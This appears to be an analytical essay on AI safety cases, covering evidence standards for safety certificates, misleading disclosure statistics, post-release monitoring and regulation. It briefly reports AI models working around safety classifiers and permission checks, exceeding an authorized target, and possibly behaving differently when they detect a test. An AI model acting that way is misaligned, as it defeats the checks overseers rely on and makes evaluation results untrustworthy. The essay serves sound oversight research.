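Safety engineers know a worse version of this problem. In September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had recently been completed. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, because the fleet had been flying for over 30 years, and had treated the case as paperwork. They left 40% of the hazards marked "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft.

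Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that the form itself encourages this. People who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and give less weight to evidence that it isn't. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, so that they find hazards they can still remove.

Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that rubber-stamp a decision, and they warn that those for frontier AI could become an example. Most frontier AI safety cases concern whether to release a finished model. By then the lab has spent heavily on the model, and an unfavorable conclusion is very inconvenient. In other industries, engineers begin the case when development begins, use it to choose between designs, and update it until the system goes out of service. An AI lab working this way might examine, before adopting a new architecture,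 whether it would make a model's reasoning harder to read.

Another critic, Ryan Greenblatt, thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development. Their reply answers the objection only for labs that start collecting evidence early.

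Recording doubts is one remedy. Clymer and colleagues suggested also reviewing a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. Even so, a lab might still learn something from a colleague's best argument against release. Recorded doubts protect people only if somebody has to resolve them before release. The Nimrod safety case listed the fatal hazard as open, and the aircraft kept flying.

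Independent review is another remedy, and it depends on what reviewers may see and publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based on the August report alone. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop its publication, but did neither. In the same month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get access similar to that of employees. It also set conditions for independence, including that evaluators hold no shares in the company.

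Giving outside researchers more access does not automatically give the public more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the researchers could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers can therefore see how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check the argument themselves.

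OpenAI has tried to build opposition into the process. Its guidelines of September 28, 2026, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, call for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Because the requirement applies during training, it partly answers the objection that AI safety cases come too late. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of ability. That new complexity also weakens any argument based on the record of earlier models.

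*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the review procedure in OpenAI's guidelines. Once the safety argument is complete, someone other than its author writes a dissent that looks for flaws in it and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to respond. The argument then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies can read the documents, and auditors must get enough access to check that the argument holds. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security vulnerability, OpenAI has to activate a plan for pausing all affected runs.

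A lab could use the same procedure for a certificate. In the example, the dissenter would probably start with the 400 scenarios and ask how many of the sessions the agent had recognized as tests. Requiring an answer also deals with the failure in the Nimrod case, where open hazards stayed open. But the dissenter, the training team and the leaders with vetoes all work for the company that wants to finish the model. OpenAI was also still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

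Such a procedure works only if employees can object without risking their jobs. Within weeks of publishing the guidelines, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had co-led its safety cases program. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni maintain that they acted within company norms and worry that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. The letter gives only their side. If their former colleagues are afraid, a dissent that finds no serious flaw in a safety case would be weaker evidence than it appears, because its author might have found one and left it out.

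## Wording the certificate

The lab in the example now has to turn its results into sentences it can sign.

### The example, line by line

| Step | Ceiling on the rate of B | Sessions with B allowed per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 clean sessions, treated as independent | 3.0 in 10,000 | 300,000 | Measured |
| 25 related variants of each scenario | 1.0 in 1,000 | 1 million | An approximation; the correlation of 0.1 is an assumption |
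| A grader that catches 80% of cases | 1.3 in 1,000 | 1.3 million | Measured on known cases; the lab assumes that others resemble them |
| Real use, with w = 50 and s = 1% | 7.4 in 100 | 74 million | Estimated from past traffic; the lab assumes that future sessions resemble it |

With the same correlation, Kaur's preferred beta-binomial model for the second step lowers the final ceiling from 7.4% to 4.8%. If each scenario counts only once, the ceiling is about 48%. The ceiling therefore varies tenfold with a correlation that the clean test could not measure.

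Going from the test to real use raises the ceiling almost 60-fold because the test was a poor match for how customers use the agent, not because of any known fault in the agent. If the lab had chosen its 10,000 sessions so that w was 2 and s was 0.1%, the same calculation would give a ceiling of about 3.5 in 1,000. The safety case in the last section stayed below 1 in 1,000 because it used a factor of 2 and treated the sessions as independent.

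The 95% confidence applies only to the clean test. If the lab uses the lower bound of 72% for its grader, the final ceiling rises to 8.1%. If it also has 95% confidence in w and in s, and the assumed correlation is right, it can claim 80% confidence in the result. The certificate should also explain that 74 million leaks is a ceiling, not a prediction, and that the true number could be zero.

### Sentences the lab could sign

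| Kind of claim | The lab could sign | It could not sign | Missing premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed result | "Our grader flagged B in none of 10,000 test sessions. It caught 80 of 100 known cases." | "The agent never leaked data in our tests." | The grader misses nothing |
| Rate | "With 95% confidence, B occurs in at most 1.3 in 1,000 sessions from our test source, if the correlation within scenarios is 0.1 and our grader catches 80% of cases." | "At most 1.3 in 1,000 customer sessions will lead to B." | Customers' sessions are no riskier than the test's |
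| Forecast | "If the trend in our riskiest tests continues, we expect about 1,300 cases of B in a billion sessions like those we tested. We have not checked the trend beyond one input in 1,000." | "B will occur at most 1,300 times a year." | The trend continues, and customers' sessions contain no other kind of failure |
| Proved property | "Whatever the model outputs, version 2.1 of our email tool sends nothing to an address that is not on the approved list." | "The agent provably cannot leak data." | Data can leave only by email, and every address on the list is safe |
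| Argued judgment | "We think there is less than a 10% chance that the agent leaks data more often when it takes a session to be real. This is our judgment from its training and from experiments, not a measured probability." | "Tests show that the agent behaves the same way in real use." | The experiments would have revealed a difference |

A lab can sometimes make an unsupported claim honest by stating and defending the assumptions it depends on. For customers' sessions, it could write, "With 80% confidence, B occurs in at most 8.1% of customer sessions, if the correlation within scenarios is 0.1 and no kind of session is more than 50 times as common in use as in our test, apart from at most 1% of use." This sentence belongs next to the ceiling of 1.3 in 1,000, because customers will otherwise apply that smaller number to their own sessions.

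### True statements that mislead

A lab that never looked for behavior B could truthfully write, "We found no evidence of B." In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. A later section covers internal and external attempts to break the safeguards, but someone who reads only the summary can't judge how likely those attempts were to succeed. It would be more informative to write, "Our testers found no critical jailbreak, using a procedure that had exposed nine of ten deliberately weakened models."

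A small percentage can also mislead readers who mistake what it is a percentage of. In the same summary, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5.1 had sometimes worked around safety classifiers or permission checks during internal use, in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions". A completion is one model output. If each session has 200 completions and each case occurs in a different session, 0.01% of completions is 2% of sessions. The figure also includes only the cases that monitoring caught.

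OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a new test based on the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so "in 0% of cases". The passage does not give the number of cases or make clear whether Astra also ran without safeguards. If the conditions were the same, even ten clean trials would be good evidence of an improvement, because a model with a 48% failure rate would pass all ten only about once in 700 attempts. But ten clean trials would show, with 95% confidence, only that Astra's own failure rate is below about 26%.

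Improvements are much harder to show when failures are already rare. Kaur calculates that a lab needs about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is about 23%.

Graded words such as "low" are also a problem because they don't show how much a risk has changed. In its September system card, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low". The reason, already discussed in its August risk report, was greater uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a less favorable judgment, but a reader can't tell from the ratings whether the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the next system card, Mowshowitz (2026) calls Anthropic's judgments about risk categories "a function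 of vibes". He still tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment remains low, and thinks this way of deciding usually gives good results. But he complains that nobody outside the company knows what score on the biological tests would have crossed the threshold.

OpenAI's ratings concern what a model can do. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the company rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol "Critical" for cybersecurity, and that it rated Astra "High" for AI self-improvement and Sol below that level. Tests can directly support a high rating, because a model that completes a task has shown that it can. Placing Sol below "High" is partly a claim about what Sol can't do, so it depends on how well the testers brought out Sol's abilities.

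Labs can also say that a test result was inconclusive. Anthropic did this after a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range of its threshold for harmful manipulation. The test used simulated people as targets, and it appeared to be so easy that it couldn't distinguish between strong models.

### What each certificate must state

Kaur proposes a 22-field template, which a lab would complete once for each kind of harm and each model. The table below combines its main fields with the conditions that earlier sections showed to be necessary. The details in the table are invented.

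| Item | Entry for the example |
|---|---|
| Behavior | Sending a customer's private data to an address outside the customer's company |
| Model version | Agent 4.2, with its standing instructions and output filter |
| Tools and permissions | Email, files and web browser; may read the customer database; no contact with other agents |
| Source of inputs | 400 scenarios written by the lab, 200 steps per session, no attackers |
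| Trial unit | One session |
| Counts | 0 flagged out of 10,000; 25 variants per scenario |
| Grader accuracy | Caught 80 of 100 known cases; lower bound 72% |
| Positive control | Ten models trained to do B; the test exposed nine |
| Assumptions | Correlation of 0.1; w = 50; s = 1%; the agent is no more likely to do B when it takes a session to be real |
| Expiry | Three months after signing |
| Events that cancel it | Retraining; a new tool or permission; s above 1%; a failure rate above the ceiling; a kind of B that the grader misses |

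The model version on the certificate has to specify the safeguards, because the same weights can be sold in different forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products with the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while Mythos is for approved organizations, so a certificate for "Claude 5.2" would leave unclear which product it covers.

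Test results also depend on the scoring rules. According to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier* (Martino Lena, 2026), OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested GPT-6 Astra's dangerous abilities, which assumes that the model could have done any task it declined. This is cautious when a lab wants to claim that the model lacks an ability, but a lab that counted refusals as failures would report a weaker model from the same transcripts.

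Kaur also asks labs to set in advance the smallest difference a test should detect, and to report how much a clean result changed the odds. In the example, the lab might compare a model that fails once in 1,000 sessions with one that fails half as often. With a perfect grader, 10,000 clean, independent sessions would lower the odds on the worse model more than a hundredfold. After the correction for related scenarios, the same number of sessions would lower the odds only about fourfold.

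If a harm is probably too rare for any feasible test, Kaur wants the lab to say so and name the other evidence it relies on. Labs can fill in most of the remaining fields without new experiments because they already have the data.

Kaur's preliminary audit of nine public disclosures found none that reported how strongly the trials depended on each other. For example, in the model card for Claude 2, four of 328 prompts led to a response that counted as harmful, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt and did not publish how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Each of the four prompts could have produced between one and five harmful responses, so the rate per response, which is what users would want to know, was anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%.

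### Monitoring after release

The lab can quickly replace the certificate's weakest assumptions with data from real use. Suppose it checks 1,000 randomly chosen customer sessions a day with its 80% grader. After ten days without a flag, the ceiling for that period's use is 3.7 in 10,000, about 200 times lower than the original 7.4%. The lab no longer needs w or s, because these sessions come from the use distribution. It also doesn't need the correction for related scenarios if customers' sessions are independent.

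Further progress is much slower.

| Ceiling | Clean sessions needed | Time at 1,000 sessions a day | Time if the grader checks every session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,700 | 4 days | 2 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 370,000 | 1 year | 3 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3.7 million | 10 years | 33 hours |
| 1 in a billion | 3.7 billion | 10,000 years | 4 years |

Checking every session is much faster, but if the grader wrongly flagged one session in 10,000, people would have to review 100,000 false alarms a year. The lab will also update its agent long before four years are up. If it releases a new version every three months and checks 1,000 sessions a day, it cannot get the ceiling for any version below about 4 in 100,000.

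Random checks are equally slow to reveal that a certificate is wrong. With one session in 2,740 checked and a grader that catches 80% of cases, customers experience B about 3,400 times for every case the lab finds. This ratio doesn't depend on how often B occurs, but the average wait for the first flag does. It is about two weeks if B occurs once in 10,000 sessions and more than three years if B occurs once in a million. For a harm that must never happen, the lab needs safeguards that prevent it, because sampling will usually find it too late.

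Customers may report some failures, but they won't notice a quiet leak, and a lab can overlook failures in its own records. Brinsa (2026) notes in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that the earliest of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July had been in its logs for about three months. The company found them only after a competitor's disclosure led it to search. A three-month certificate could have expired before anyone knew it should have been canceled.

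The expiry date guards against changes that nobody detects. In the earlier example, where a new kind of use doubled every month, s passed 1% in the fourth month, so a six-month certificate would have been wrong for part of its term. Clean monitoring data can justify a renewal, but they describe past sessions, so the lab still has to assume that the next three months will be similar.

Labs have begun to build parts of such a system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misaligned behavior by simulating deployment on the company's internal coding traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a change log, so readers can see later corrections. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary process for tracking, investigating and disclosing misaligned behavior, and included six reports on cases from the previous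 six months. To support a certificate, these reports would also have to identify which published claims each case weakens.

### What current law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to write and publish their own framework for managing risk, including risk from models they use only internally (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). A developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

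*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53's approach as trusting companies to design their safety practices while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The approach produces evidence for later laws, but it also rewards vagueness. A lab that puts a measured failure rate in its framework risks a fine for exceeding it, whereas it is much harder to prove that a lab broke a promise to take "appropriate" measures.

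Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria from established risk management. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 54%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development. The scores involve judgment, measure written commitments instead of actual practice, and date from 2025, so they may not describe the current frameworks. But a company that hasn't stated how much risk it accepts can't show that a ceiling of 1.3 in 1,000, or any other, is low enough.

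The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A company can demonstrate compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice, which requires it to give regulators a safety framework that meets set criteria. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections. Martino Lena objects that the code lets companies decide what counts as adequate justification and how much to give. Two labs could therefore support the same claim with very different amounts of evidence.

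American consumer law comes closer to the standard of honesty in the first section, because it considers how a reader will understand a claim. Brinsa, writing for a consultancy, summarizes the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) test. A statement or omission is deceptive if it concerns something important and is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. Companies also need a reasonable basis for objective claims before they publish them. A lab could break these rules by advertising "never leaks data" based on 10,000 clean sessions, even if no leak ever occurred.

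The FTC has confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). An FTC spokesperson confirmed only that the agency had subpoenaed the two companies over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* quotes no allegation about particular safety statements. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, citing one person familiar with the matter, reports that the subpoenas demand marketing materials as well as documents on security incidents and safeguards. The inquiry could therefore extend to what the labs told customers, but the FTC has not said that it will.

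On October 14, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. No court has yet decided whether the claims are true.

### Certification and false assurance

Supporters of formal certification can point out that labs already make public safety claims, so the question is whether outsiders can check them. Kaur compares AI testing with medicine. Regulators once treated small trials without observed side effects as evidence that a drug was safe. After thalidomide and other failures, they required larger trials with plans registered in advance, and a trial could support only the claims its size justified. Kaur wants the same for AI, with test plans published beforehand and independent bodies judging whether a test is good enough for the claim. A signed certificate would also give customers and courts a definite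 statement to hold the lab to.

Critics can reply that readers will remember the certificate and forget its conditions. A customer who learns that an agent is "certified against data leaks" may trust it with tasks or tools that the certificate excludes. Labs would have a reason to certify against harms that are easy to define and test. The gravest harms might get no certificate because they are too rare or too vague. Certification could also become mere paperwork, which safety engineers call "paper safety", especially if the lab pays the certifier.

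Martino Lena's deeper objection is that deciding what counts as harm, which errors are worse and when to stop testing involves value judgments that better science will not settle. Outside experts can't settle them either if they grade a model against standards the lab has chosen. Martino Lena thinks it too optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards for such a fast-moving technology. Regulators should instead keep a public list of the points at which labs make these choices, and require labs to disclose and explain each one. A certificate could include those explanations, which a simple pass or fail would leave out.

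Competition makes voluntary certificates especially weak. A customer comparing two agents might see "at most 8.1% of customer sessions" from an honest lab and "0% of cases" from a rival that ran 50 trials. The rival's agent looks perfect, but its test supports a ceiling no lower than 5.8%, and only for inputs from its own test source. The honest lab loses business because it published its assumptions, and it may leave them out of its next announcement.

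Regulators could remove this penalty by requiring every lab to report in the same form, without awarding a seal of safety. The rival would then have to state its 50 trials, its ceiling and its linking assumption next to the zero. Customers might still look only at the zero, but a competitor, journalist or insurer could calculate how strong the evidence behind it was.
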